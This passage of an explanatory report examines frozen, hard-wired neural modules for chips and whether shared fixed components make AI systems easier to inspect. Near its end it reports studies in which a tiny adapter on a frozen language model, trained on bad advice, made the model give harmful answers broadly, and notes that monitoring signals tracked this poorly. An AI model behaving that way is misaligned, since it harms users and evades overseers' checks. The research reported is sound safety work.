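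The plan needs components that change slowly, so the low cost of changing the weights is a further problem. Taalas is trying to sell chips by making it quick and cheap to build in new weights, and falkai expects makers of consumer devices to welcome a fixed model because it gives customers a reason to buy a new gadget each year. Each chip would then keep the same weights for life, but manufacturers would replace the version on sale as often as they replace other products.

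So far, the industry has standardised whole language models rather than separate modules. The HC1, ROMA and Liu and colleagues' processor each fix a complete model in the chip, from reading the input to choosing the next word. This gives developers the cost saving but not the separate parts that Tiplady's safety argument depends on.

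## How can the tradeoffs be tested in software before a chip exists?

In the discussion of *AI Safety Endgame Stories*, Tiplady suggested a test that needs no special hardware. Researchers would train a subnetwork on one task, place it under two top networks with different goals, and measure how much training they avoid by not training two "visual cortexes". He expected no gain in performance, because software lacks a custom chip's speed, but he thought the test could show the approach's drawbacks. If the shared part were complex enough, avoiding retraining might make the approach worthwhile even without a chip.

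### What software can measure

Freezing weights in software affects a network's outputs the same way as fixing them in a digital chip, provided both use the same number format. Researchers can therefore measure accuracy and training computation on an ordinary GPU.

Researchers can't measure the chip's speed in software. A GPU processes frozen weights the same way as trainable ones, so a frozen module runs no faster than a trainable one. To estimate speed and energy use, researchers have to design the circuits, at least on paper, and calculate their size, timing and power.

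### FixyNN: six tasks on one frozen front end

The closest to a completed version of Tiplady's test comes from the chip designer Arm. *FixyNN* (Whatmough, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a two-part chip for mobile devices. The first layers of an image classifier would have their weights fixed in the circuits, and an ordinary programmable accelerator would run the rest. To find out how many layers they could fix, the researchers first froze layers in software.

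The researchers trained MobileNet-0.25, a compact network with 0.47 million weights, on ImageNet. They then adapted it to six other tasks: recognising everyday objects in 100 classes (CIFAR-100) or 10 classes (CIFAR-10), house numbers, flowers, aircraft and German traffic signs. For each task, they kept the ImageNet weights in the first layers and trained the later layers on the new images. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the whole network on each task.

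The table gives accuracy in per cent. The last column shows estimated operations per unit of energy, relative to a fully programmable chip with the same area of 3 square millimetres. These estimates come from an earlier version of the work, Whatmough, Zhou and colleagues (2018), *Energy Efficient Hardware for On-Device CNN Inference via Transfer Learning*.

| Layers fixed | Operations fixed (%) | Flowers | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | Aircraft | Energy efficiency |
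|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 88.1 | 95.8 | 93.5 | 72.8 | 97.7 | 67.7 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 27.1 | 88.3 | 95.7 | 93.3 | 72.5 | 97.8 | 66.7 | 1.43 |
| 7 | 44.3 | 87.5 | 95.8 | 92.7 | 72.0 | 95.0 | 64.0 | 1.93 |
| 11 | 77.0 | 86.9 | 94.6 | 91.7 | 71.1 | 89.2 | 56.7 | 4.63 |
| 14 | 97.0 | 82.8 | 91.0 | 85.3 | 68.5 | 59.3 | 41.9 | not reported |

With 77 per cent of the operations fixed, four tasks lost less than 2 points each, but aircraft recognition fell from 67.7 to 56.7 per cent and traffic sign recognition from 97.7 to 89.2. It would have been hard to guess which tasks would lose the most, because telling flowers apart takes fine detail just as telling aircraft apart does, yet flowers lost only 1.2 points. A manufacturer who had tested only the four tasks with small losses might have fixed 11 layers and discovered the larger losses after making the chips.

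The researchers also tested a network with nine times as many weights, but only on CIFAR-100. Fixing 11 layers lowered its accuracy by 1.6 points, compared with 1.7 for the small network, so the larger size hardly helped in this test.

### Why retraining the normalisation values helps

The fixed layers in the table weren't completely fixed. MobileNet follows each convolution with batch normalisation, which puts each channel (the map of one feature across the image) on a standard scale. It then multiplies the standardised value z by a trained number γ and adds another trained number β. The next step replaces negative results with zero:

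output = max(0, γz + β)

Suppose γ is 1 and β is 0, and on ImageNet photographs z mostly lies between −2 and 2. About half the values are positive and pass through. If the same channel gives values between −3 and −1 on close-ups of house numbers, every output is zero and the next layer receives nothing from it. Raising β to 2 moves the values to between −1 and 1, which preserves some differences between images without changing the convolution weights.

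The proposed chip keeps these numbers in small rewritable registers. With seven layers fixed, retraining the numbers raised accuracy by 0.8 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the task. With all 14 convolutional layers fixed, it raised accuracy on the house-number task from 48.0 to 91.0 per cent.

The retrained numbers work much like an adapter and have the same drawbacks. Training them still requires computing gradients through the fixed layers, and two tasks can't share one pass over an image.

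Whatmough and colleagues didn't measure training cost, which Tiplady mainly asked about. By the usual FLOP count, fixing 77 per cent of the operations should save about 26 per cent of the computation in each training step, or about 51 per cent if the normalisation values aren't retrained. The total saving also depends on how many steps each version needs, which they didn't compare. They also didn't report repeated runs, so small differences, such as the 0.2-point gain on flowers with four layers fixed, probably mean little.

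### From 68.5 times to 1.42 times

The researchers never made the chip. They wrote DeepFreeze, a program that turns a trained network into a circuit description with the weights built in, and used commercial design software to estimate the circuit's area, speed and power. For the programmable part, they used published figures for NVDLA, an open-source accelerator from Nvidia.

Averaged across layers, the fixed circuits were 68.5 times as energy-efficient as the programmable ones. When the researchers required every task to stay within 2 points of full fine-tuning and the chip to be under 3 square millimetres, they could fix only four layers. The whole system was then only 1.42 times as efficient and 1.15 times as fast as a fully programmable chip of the same size.

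Most of the difference follows from the share of the work that remains programmable. Four layers account for 27.1 per cent of the operations, so the other 72.9 per cent use as much energy as before:

1 / (0.729 + 0.271/68.5) = 1.36

Even if the fixed layers used no energy, the result would be only 1.37. The reported figure is slightly higher, apparently because the fully programmable chip in the comparison needs a larger accelerator, which is a little less efficient.

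The researchers partly solved this by fixing seven layers but letting the aircraft and traffic-sign systems take their input from the fourth. Those two systems then ran 1.48 times as efficiently as on a programmable chip, and the other four ran 1.92 times as efficiently. The aircraft and traffic-sign systems also ran at 0.98 times the programmable chip's speed, because they left part of the fixed circuitry idle.

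The study's accuracy tests used full-precision weights, but its hardware estimates assumed 8-bit weights, half of them zero. Whatmough and colleagues argue that rounding and removing weights would harm fixed and fine-tuned networks equally, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. A developer who fine-tunes the whole network can adjust every layer to offset rounding errors, but on this chip only the later layers and the normalisation values can be adjusted.

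### Replacing the module with an ordinary one

An efficiency comparison is useful only if both systems do the job equally well. Ma, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Optical Neural Networks Should Be Evaluated by Function, Not Only Physics*, propose a way to ensure this for optical hardware. In an optical neural network, light does part of the calculation. The hardware encodes numbers in a beam, passes the beam through masks or waveguides and measures what comes out. Ordinary digital layers usually process the data before or after the optical step, so a good score for the whole system doesn't show how much the optics contributed.

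Their method has three steps:

1. Define the module's boundary, by stating which numbers go in, which come out, and their sizes and limits.
2. Take the module out and train ordinary digital modules in its place, with the same data and the same measure of success. Try enough of them to find one that does worse, one that does better and one that roughly matches.
3. Compare energy or speed with the digital module that matches, for each complete use of the module rather than for each operation.

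Operation counts can make optical hardware look far more powerful than it is. Several masks in a beam's path can be equivalent to a single linear layer, even though each mask is called a "layer" in optics. Some papers count every input pixel as connected to every output pixel. Others count how many operations a computer would need to simulate the light, which has little to do with how many it would need to do the task.

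Ma and colleagues examined 16 recent papers on optical computing that they chose as representative, though they say the survey isn't complete. None of the papers replaced only the optical module with a digital one. Four replaced the whole system on at least some of their tasks, which served roughly the same purpose because the rest of the system was simple. None of the 16 isolated the optics in its speed or energy claims.

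In the main example, an optical system generates images of handwritten digits. A digital network with 3.3 million weights turns random noise into a pattern of 32 by 32 numbers, light carries the pattern through a trained mask, and a sensor records the image. The table shows the results of replacing the optics with digital modules. The score measures how much the generated images differ from real ones, so lower is better.

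| Module | Weights in the module | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer | 1.05 million | 109.6 |
| Optical module, simulated | none in the usual sense | 92.9 |
| Two-layer network | 526,000 | 91.0 |
| Three-layer network | 280,000 | 93.7 |
| Small convolutional network | 75,000 | 35.7 |

The optical module therefore does about as well as a small two- or three-layer network. Those networks need 1.05 and 0.56 million FLOP per image, while the optical system's designers estimated that simulating the light would take 58 million. An energy claim based on the simulation would overstate the digital work the optics replaces by a factor of 55 to 104.

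The convolutional network produced much better images, but it needs more computation than some other alternatives to the optics. It applies each weight at all 1,024 positions in the image, for a total of roughly 150 million FLOP. The optics might still save energy for someone who accepts their lower image quality.

The comparison might be unfair to the optics because researchers know how to train digital networks well, while optical ones are harder to train. Ma and colleagues tried to avoid this by training every digital module with one standard recipe and using the simulated optics, which scored better than the real device. A match between digital and optical modules also applies only to the task tested, which is enough for comparing energy use on that task.

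Hard-wired chips need the same kind of comparison. With 11 layers fixed, FixyNN scores 71.1 on CIFAR-100, but its 4.63-fold gain is measured against a system that scores 72.8. A fairer baseline would be a smaller, fully trained network that also scores 71.1, running on the programmable accelerator. That network would presumably use less energy than the larger one, so FixyNN's advantage would shrink. Likewise, Taalas's heavily rounded Llama should be compared with the cheapest GPU model that answers equally well.

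### A design for the two-network test

A fuller version of Tiplady's test could combine the comparisons that earlier studies made separately. In this proposed design, researchers would train a visual module on a broad set of photographs and then build systems for two new tasks in six ways.

| Arrangement | What trains for the new tasks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Separate networks from scratch | Everything | Measures the cost that reuse is meant to avoid |
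| Joint training from scratch | One shared visual part and both top networks, together | Shows what sharing achieves without earlier training |
| Fine-tuned module | A copy of the module for each task, and the top networks | Shows what reuse achieves without freezing |
| Frozen module | The top networks | Imitates a chip with no rewritable weights |
| Frozen module with adapters | The top networks and small added sets of weights | Imitates a chip with some rewritable memory |
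| Frozen random module | The top networks | Shows what the top networks can do without a trained module |

The random module matters because random parts produced some of the apparent benefit of reuse in the game-playing networks and in CALM. It also tests a weak point in Tiplady's plan, the hope that the top network would be too small to relearn vision. If a top network does nearly as well with a random module as with the trained one, it can evidently learn most of what it needs by itself. A high score with the trained module would then not be evidence that the system relies on that module.

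Every arrangement needs the same data and the same amount of tuning. The networks trained from scratch should come in several sizes, because a specialised network may need far fewer weights than the shared module. Testing only networks as large as the module would then exaggerate the advantage of reuse.

Researchers would record two main results, the FLOP needed to reach a fixed score and the score reached with a fixed number of FLOP. Suppose a frozen module reaches 80 per cent accuracy after 1 unit of compute and never gets above 84, while a fine-tuned one reaches 80 per cent after 3 units and 90 per cent after 10. The frozen module needs a third of the compute to reach 80 per cent, but it is at least 6 points behind at 10 units. Either result alone would be misleading, so researchers should publish the whole training curve.

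The researchers should separately report the compute used to train the shared module, so that readers can work out how many tasks must reuse it before it saves compute overall. They should also record the FLOP each finished system needs per image.

The runs would differ in the share of the module's operations that is frozen, say 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent, and in the distance between the first task and the second. The first task could always be naming everyday objects. The second could be naming aircraft, reading traffic signs or estimating how far away each point in a scene is, in order of increasing distance. The researchers would have to rank the tasks before seeing any results, or they might call a task "distant" only because freezing failed on it.

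The test is practical with small networks. Three of the arrangements have nothing frozen and need one version each, while the other three need four each, for a total of 15 versions. With three pairs of tasks and five random starting points, there would be 225 pairs of systems to train. Each small network in the optical study took 30 to 60 minutes to train. At an hour per task, training all the systems would take about 450 GPU-hours, plus the time needed to search for good settings and train the module itself.

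### Adding the limits of a chip

The first round would use full-precision numbers, with no limit on how much the module can pass to the top network. Researchers would then add the limits of a real chip one at a time to see which one causes a loss.

Quantisation is the easiest to imitate. The software maps each weight or activation to one of a small number of "bins", as *On Hardening DNNs against Noisy Computations* (2025) describes. With 4 bits, weights between −1 and 1 might be limited to 15 evenly spaced values, one-seventh apart. A weight of 0.30 then becomes 0.286, and a weight of 0.05 becomes 0. With 8 bits, 0.05 becomes about 0.047. The researchers should round the frozen module's weights before they train anything on top of it, because a real chip would already have its rounding errors built in.

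Researchers could also test the width of the interface without special software. A module that passes on 4,096 numbers of 16 bits sends about 65,000 bits per image. Researchers could add a layer that reduces these to 64 numbers of 8 bits, or 512 bits, and try several widths in between. They would have to train this layer with the module and then freeze it, because a layer retrained for each task could pick out what that task needs, which a fixed chip couldn't do.

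Noise matters only if the chip computes with analog quantities, because a digital circuit gives the same answer every time. In analog in-memory computing, each weight is the conductance of a tiny device. The inputs arrive as voltages, each device passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage, and the currents add up in a shared wire. This multiplies the inputs by a whole matrix of weights at once without fetching the weights, but every quantity is slightly inexact.

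An established simulator exists for such chips, IBM's Analog Hardware Acceleration Kit, or AIHWKit. Le Gallo, Lammie and colleagues (2023), in *Using the IBM Analog In-Memory Hardware Acceleration Kit for Neural Network Training*, describe how it replaces ordinary layers in PyTorch, the common software for neural networks, with imperfect ones. Leaving out some scaling, each output is

y = f_out( Σ (w + noise) × (f_in(x) + noise) + noise )

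Here f_in and f_out are the converters between digital numbers and analog signals, and each can represent only a limited number of values. Users can set the size of each kind of noise and the resolution of each converter separately, or switch off all the imperfections, so the simulator suits a test that adds one limit at a time. IBM also bases some settings on real devices. According to *Guidance and Control Neural Network Acceleration using Memristors* (2025), one of its noise models comes from measurements on an array of a million memory cells.

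AIHWKit estimates accuracy but not speed or energy. Le Gallo and colleagues list another simulator, NeuroSim, that also estimates performance, but when they wrote, it didn't support transformers, the design behind most language models.

### Frozen weights on a simulated analog chip

In *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, Li, Wu and Chen (2026) used AIHWKit to test an arrangement close to the fifth one in the table, a frozen module with adapters. They placed the attention weights from the first six blocks of Llama 3 8B on simulated analog arrays, kept them frozen and trained a rank-8 LoRA to answer questions. The LoRA's weights were also on analog arrays.

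The system's score on a measure of how closely its answers match the correct ones fell from 48.5 with perfect inputs to 31.5 with 7-bit input converters and 2 per cent noise. A few unusually large activations cause much of the difficulty. The converter scales its range to fit the largest input, and its error can be up to 1/126 of that input. The error is at most 0.008 if the largest input is 1, but can reach 0.4 if it is 50, which may be larger than most of the other inputs.

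To reduce this error, the researchers shrank the large inputs to the frozen weights and enlarged the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves the ideal output unchanged. For the LoRA, they sent the eight most troublesome channels along a separate path. Together, the changes raised the score to 43.9. But the simulation assumes that the separate path has perfect inputs and outputs, so a real chip might recover less.

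The rescaling would be harder for a standard component. Li and colleagues chose the scaling factors by running sample data through the model before they fixed the weights. A manufacturer would have to choose them before knowing how customers will use the component, and inputs that are small in the manufacturer's sample data may be large in a customer's data.

The comparison also shows why limits should be added one at a time. The researchers introduced the 7-bit converters and the noise together, so it's unclear which contributed more to the drop from 48.5 to 31.5. They varied the precision of the LoRA's weights separately, in tests on another language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cutting the possible values for each weight from 100 to 20 raised the loss from 0.755 to 0.873. Keeping 100 values and adding 4-bit inputs with 2 per cent noise raised it only to 0.785.

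Coarse weights cause a further problem if developers train the adapters on the chip itself. With 100 steps between −1 and 1, the smallest possible change to a weight is 0.02, so the chip can't apply an update of 0.003. Repeated updates of that size have no effect either, unless ordinary digital memory adds them up until they amount to a full step, which takes seven updates in this case. When Li and colleagues left out this memory, Llama 3 8B scored 35.51 with perfect inputs with each of two optimisers. The identical scores suggest that hardly any updates reached the weights. Developers can avoid this problem by training the adapters in software and loading the finished weights onto the chip.

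### Which results would count for and against reuse

Researchers should define success before they start. A reasonable rule, borrowed from FixyNN, is that no task may fall more than 2 points below full fine-tuning. By this rule, FixyNN passes with four layers fixed but fails with seven, where aircraft recognition loses 3.7 points.

The best result for Tiplady's idea would be a fully frozen module that stays within 2 points on every task, including the most distant one, and reaches a useful score with much less training than a network built from scratch. The random module would have to do clearly worse. The result would also need to hold with 4-bit weights and a narrow interface, because those make a chip cheap.

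If fine-tuning did well and freezing did badly, the test would support the way companies already use base models but would give no reason to make a chip. If the frozen module needed adapters to stay within 2 points, that result would favour chips with some rewritable memory, like the HC1. Inspectors would then have to check each set of adapters too, which would remove part of the benefit of a fixed component.

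Reuse would look like a mistake if a small network trained from scratch matched the frozen module and took less computation to run. The case for reuse would also look weak if the module helped only with tasks close to its original training, since a standard component needs many different users. If joint training clearly beat the frozen module, the first thing to check would be whether the module had learned from the wrong data. Training a better module and repeating the test would show whether the fault lay in that module or in freezing.

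Tiplady expected reuse to be worthwhile only once the shared parts became expensive enough, so a failure with small networks wouldn't refute him. Researchers could repeat the test with modules of several sizes and see whether the gap between freezing and fine-tuning narrows as the modules grow. FixyNN's accuracy losses of 1.7 and 1.6 points on CIFAR-100 show almost no narrowing, but two small networks and one task are too little evidence to establish a trend.

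### What simulation misses

A simulator includes only the faults its designers know about and choose to model. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) criticises early models of analog chips for treating every imperfection as random noise or simple rounding, which overlooks systematic errors and differences between individual devices. This matters for a frozen module because random errors partly cancel when a layer adds up thousands of products, while errors in the same direction add up. Two chips with the same intended weights could also behave differently, so a head that works on one might do worse on the other.

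Weights in analog memory can also change over time. In phase-change memory, one of the more mature types, conductance drifts. AIHWKit can model this drift, but users have to turn it on, and a test that covers only a chip's first hour would miss most of it. A digital chip with hard-wired weights doesn't have this problem.

Ma and colleagues note that the best result in simulation is often an upper limit on what a prototype can achieve. Their optical image generator scored 92.9 in simulation, while its designers had reported 131 for the physical device. The 131 comes from fewer images, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but some of the gap probably reflects imperfections in the hardware.

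Estimates for digital chips also depend on assumptions. Whatmough and colleagues assumed that the fixed circuits draw no power while they wait for the slower programmable part. Real circuits leak some current even when idle, so the true efficiency would be somewhat lower. The estimates also leave out the network's final classification layer, which fetches its weights from memory and which the researchers never expected to be fixed in hardware. Including its energy use would further reduce the overall gain from the fixed layers.

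## Do shared, frozen modules make a system easier to inspect?

Tiplady's argument that fixed components make a system easier to inspect has five premises:

1. What researchers learn about a frozen module stays true.
2. Many users share the cost of studying it.
3. The module does what its label says.
4. The trainable rest of the system is too small to hide anything important.
5. Inspecting the parts is enough to inspect the whole.

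### Do findings about a frozen module stay true?

Anyone can repeat a measurement on a frozen module years later and get the same result, but people most want to know how the module will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. Suppose one channel of a visual module computes max(0, x − 10). In the inspector's test images, x never goes above 8, so the channel always outputs 0 and the inspector records it as inactive. A new customer then uses the module on night-time images, where x reaches 13 and the channel outputs 3. The original measurement was correct and the weights haven't changed, but the record misleads the new customer. Popular modules are especially likely to have this problem because customers will use them in ways that their developers never planned.

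Findings can also survive some retraining, which weakens the case for freezing. One common tool for studying a network is a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that rewrites a layer's activations h as a sum of directions from a long list:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

For any one input, nearly all the numbers a are zero. Researchers look at the inputs for which a direction is active and try to give that direction a meaning, such as "wheel" or "French text". The list then works as a dictionary for that layer. In 2024, Connor Kissane and colleagues tested whether a dictionary trained on a base model still worked after developers had turned the model into a chatbot. It usually did, though not for every model they tried.

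Later work on language models found that some features recur across differently trained models. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly in general. One 2025 study it describes used sparse autoencoders to find "persona" features that controlled this behaviour across several models and training methods. Another found that differently fine-tuned models represented the behaviour in similar directions.

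If dictionaries usually carry over, researchers can recheck a fine-tuned copy instead of studying it from scratch. But an old dictionary can look accurate and still miss what changed. If fine-tuning adds one new direction that accounts for 1 per cent of the variation in the activations, the old dictionary could still explain up to 99 per cent of it, and the rest might be what the inspector most needs to see. Unlike rechecking, freezing rules out such changes inside the module.

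### Does sharing a module share the cost of studying it?

Suppose a thorough study of a visual module costs 5 million dollars, and 500 systems use the module. If the module is frozen, one study covers all 500 systems, at 10,000 dollars per system. If each developer fine-tunes a copy and rechecking each copy costs 1 million dollars, the total is 5 + 499 × 1 = 504 million dollars. These prices are invented, but freezing the module would still save a lot if rechecking were much cheaper.

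It is less clear who would pay for such a study. Each of the 500 developers would benefit if somebody else funded it, so each has a reason to wait. The module's owner could include the cost in the price, but an owner also has a reason not to disclose faults.

Tiplady suggested another way to concentrate research on fewer networks, by building a base model so good that other developers would use it instead of training their own. The networks researchers study would then change more slowly, even without custom chips.

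Sharing a module also shares its faults, because a hidden defect can pass to every system built on it.

### Does a module do what its label says?

An inspector who sees a module labelled "find" will probably assume that it finds things. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested this assumption on neural module networks, which turn a sentence or question into a short program and run a trained module for each step. To check the sentence "all the dogs are black" against a picture, the program finds and counts the dogs, picks out and counts the black ones, and compares the two counts. People can read the program, so these networks had a reputation as easy to interpret.

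In the basic version, the modules learned only from whether the final answer was right. The researchers had experts mark which objects each module should have selected in 536 examples, and compared these with the modules' actual selections. The resulting faithfulness score runs from 0 to 1, but the modules could reach at most 0.89 because they could only choose among boxes that another network had already drawn around objects.

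| Version | Correct answers (%) | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, no modules | 71.7 | not applicable |
| Flexible counting module | 71.2 | 0.11 |
| Counting module that only adds up probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 |
| Small counting module that allows for overlapping boxes | 69.6 | 0.28 |
| The same, with "find" and "filter" first trained on labelled objects | 69.6 | 0.36 |
| The same, with each module also limited to its own words | 68.7 | 0.47 |

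The most accurate modular version was by far the least faithful. Its counting module received visual features as well as the output of the earlier modules, so it could learn to find the right objects itself and give the correct count even when the "find" module's output was meaningless.

Information also leaked between steps through the words. In one example, the "find" module was supposed to look for llamas, but its input also carried information about the word "eating" from elsewhere in the sentence. It selected none of the llamas in the picture, presumably because none was eating. When the researchers blanked out the other words, it selected the right llamas.

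The labels were more accurate for common objects than for rare ones. The "find" module scored 0.71 on dogs and 0.05 on safety pins, so an inspector who tested it only on dogs would trust it far too much.

In a version that answered questions about written passages, training some modules on their own steps made the modules much more faithful. The measure of how far they departed from their steps fell from 11.2 to 6.5, and the score for correct answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. Removing the modules for sorting and comparing raised the measure of departure to 8.4, because the remaining modules had to take over the missing work.

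Good performance, even on new kinds of problem, doesn't show that the labels are right. On the written passages, training modules on their own steps raised the score on unfamiliar types of question from 32.3 to 78.3. But on the pictures, the least faithful network tended to do best on unfamiliar types of sentence.

Freezing would prevent some of these failures. A visual component that is trained on labelled data for its own task, and then stays fixed, can't start doing the work of other modules. Another module can still learn to do the frozen component's task, as the flexible counting module did. Researchers could then study the frozen component and correctly identify what it does, while the system relied on the other module for that task.

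### Training for separate parts

Another approach is to train a network so that its parts hardly interact, in the hope that each part will then have one clear function. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divided the neurons in a layer into groups and measured how much of the layer's weight lies inside the groups:

C = (sum of squared weights within groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

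Suppose two input neurons connect to two output neurons, and each group contains one input and one output neuron. If the weights within the groups are 3 and 2 and both weights between them are 1, C is (9 + 4)/(9 + 4 + 1 + 1), or 0.87. An ordinary image network split into two groups reached only about 0.6, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. The researchers then added a loss term that rewards a high C.

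This separated the groups. A small network learned a type of addition perfectly with every part fully separated. In image classification, the ordinary network needed on average 61 per cent more weights than the separated one to recognise a given class, so researchers should have less to examine in the separated network. The training had removed at most 0.4 per cent of that network's connections, so it must also have changed how the network used the others.

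The groups did not each take on a clear function, though. The first version of the paper reported that they specialised. A later version, more cautiously titled *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, concludes that the expected benefits for interpretability didn't appear. In Gemma, a language model from Google, the groups did not specialise in different chemistry topics, and performance got worse. When the researchers left only one group active in a layer of GPT-2, an older language model, no group could handle 80 per cent of the examples by itself. Separating the groups controls which neurons exchange information, but a skill can still be spread across several groups.

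*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) is more optimistic. It extends earlier work in which a penalty on long connections made networks form clusters and made diagrams of them easier to read. It applies this approach to networks trained by reinforcement learning and proposes ways to extract the clusters and work out what each one does. Researchers still have to work that out because the clustering alone doesn't show a cluster's function.

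### GRAM: putting a capability in a known place

A developer can also decide in advance what each part should learn. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which the company AE Studio developed in collaboration with Anthropic.

The goal is to control who can use dangerous knowledge. People can use virology to develop vaccines or weapons. With data filtering, a company could train one model with virology in its data and one without, but every further combination of subjects would need another full training run.

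GRAM produces all the combinations in one run. Beside the main feed-forward network in each layer, called the core, it adds a small module for each sensitive subject. The layer's output is

h_out = E_core(h) + m₁E₁(h) + m₂E₂(h) + …

where each m is 1 if that module is on and 0 if it is off. There is no trained router. During training, the label on each batch of text determines which parts run and which parts learn:

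1. On virology text, the core and the virology module both run. The virology module always updates its weights. The shared weights, which include the core and the attention layers, update only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment).
2. On general text, the shared weights always update. In a fifth of these batches, one randomly chosen module also runs and updates, so that general performance doesn't depend on which modules are on.
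3. The modules for other subjects neither run nor learn.

After training, deleting the virology module should remove most of what the model learned only from virology text. Updating the shared weights more often helps the model learn virology, but leaves more of that knowledge in the weights that every user receives.

The compute ratio compares each model's performance with that of an ordinary model trained on everything. A ratio of 0.77 means the model does as well as the ordinary one did after 77 per cent of its training. The first test used a model with 26 million weights, trained on children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. The last column gives the ratio after an attacker fine-tunes the model on a small sample of the removed topics.

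| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA on a filtered model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matches data filtering closely in every column. A model that has never seen a story about aliens can still predict most of the words in one, so the ratio of 0.77 doesn't necessarily mean the removal was poor. MaxEnt is meant to make a finished model uncertain about the unwanted topics, but the attack almost completely reversed its effect.

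The main experiment used models of 800 million weights, trained on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. One GRAM run produced five configurations, one with no added subject and four with one subject each, while data filtering needed five runs. GRAM and LoRA came close to filtering's results on both the subjects they kept and the ones they removed, and they resisted the attack much better than MaxEnt. However, the attack used only about half a million tokens, and the researchers expect an attacker with more data to recover some of the capability even from a filtered model.

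The LoRA version is closest to Tiplady's design, because it keeps one shared model frozen and adds a separate adapter for each subject. It did about as well as GRAM overall, but there were two differences:

- Several GRAM modules can be on together. With all four on, the model was as good at virology as with the virology module alone, although the researchers had never trained it with all four on. Adding several LoRAs together made performance worse in every subject. Four modules that work in any combination give 16 configurations from one run.
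- GRAM coped better with missing labels. When only half of the training data had labels, its compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. Those methods treat unlabelled virology text as general text, so the shared weights learn from it. GRAM turns on all the modules for unlabelled text. Roland and colleagues suggest that a module that has already begun to specialise in virology then absorbs most of what such text teaches, but they haven't confirmed this.

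They also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to data filtering at every size, and the larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed subject. But Roland and colleagues note in their post on the work that larger models are still better in absolute terms at the removed subjects, such as virology, so a developer who needs to keep a model below a fixed level of skill can't rely on the trend. They trained only one model of each kind at 2 and 5 billion weights, and GRAM's result on the kept subject at 5 billion was unusually high, which they attribute to their training settings.

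GRAM has other limits. Some dangerous knowledge overlaps so much with useful knowledge that no method may be able to separate them. The researchers measured only how well the models predict text, and they don't know whether the separation would survive the later training that turns a model into a chatbot. GRAM would also complicate training, and Anthropic has not used it in its production models.

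### Knowing where a capability is

GRAM gives good evidence about where a capability is, but very little about how it works. Roland and colleagues place no constraints on what each module represents. An inspector could delete the virology module, measure the drop in performance on virology text and conclude that much of the model's virology knowledge depends on that module. But they still wouldn't know which facts the module contains, how the model combines them or what it would answer to a new question.

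For some purposes, it is enough to know which module holds a capability. A company that wants to keep virology from most of its users can delete the virology module and test whether the deletion worked. But a self-driving car needs its planning module, so an inspector who wants to know whether the module will ever sacrifice a passenger's safety to save time has to understand how it makes decisions.

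GRAM's modules are also trained alongside one particular core, so there is no reason to expect them to work in a different model. They make one model easier to control, but they don't give researchers a standard component to study once and then find in other models.

### Is the trainable part too small to hide anything?

Tiplady worried that a system could include a well-studied visual component and still learn its own hidden replacement. He thought the plausibility of this could be judged from the number of weights. If the top network, which connects the components, has no more weights than the best available visual component, a hidden replacement would have to be more compact than the best one a whole research field had produced. He compared this to someone suddenly announcing a processor with ten times the clock speed of any other.

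By contrast, if researchers couldn't explain a tenth of a top network of 100N weights, that tenth would have 10N weights, enough for several replacements. Tiplady acknowledged that many cases fall between these two.

The argument has a gap even where it seems strongest, because a hidden replacement doesn't have to be as good as the standard component. The largest DINOv3 has about 7 billion weights, and its head for labelling pixels has 927 million. The head is well below N, so it should be safe by Tiplady's rule, but it is three times as large as the 300-million-weight version of DINOv3. It could therefore in principle contain a complete visual system slightly worse than the standard one. The relevant N is the size of the smallest network that could do the job well enough, which may be far below the size of the best component. The X-ray classifier's head, with 2.1 million weights, still looks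 safe by this stricter rule.

A larger problem is that a small network can change how a system behaves without replacing any of its components. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Turner and colleagues, showed this with language models. They froze a model and trained a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible, on bad advice in a narrow field. The model then gave harmful answers to ordinary questions. In a model with 14 billion weights, a rank-1 adapter on a single matrix can add fewer than one weight per million.

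Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a frozen model of 14 billion weights and a single rank-1 adapter trained on risky financial advice. At regular points during training, they asked the model each of eight harmless questions 50 times and had another model grade the answers. Misaligned answers rose sharply soon after training began.

They also found that the effect was less robust than earlier work had suggested. At first, about 40 examples of good advice seemed to correct the model, and further training on bad advice no longer affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. A standard test with harmful requests showed no strong effect, so the change was mainly in how the model answered harmless questions. The adapter clearly changed the frozen model's behaviour, but how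 much and for how long depended on superficial details of the data.

The adapter was not easy to monitor either, even though it was small. Turner and colleagues had reported that the direction of the adapter's weights turned suddenly as misalignment appeared, which could have served as a warning sign. Rao and colleagues saw such a turn in the first round of training but not in later rounds, and such signs did not consistently match the model's behaviour.

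### Why redirecting takes so few weights

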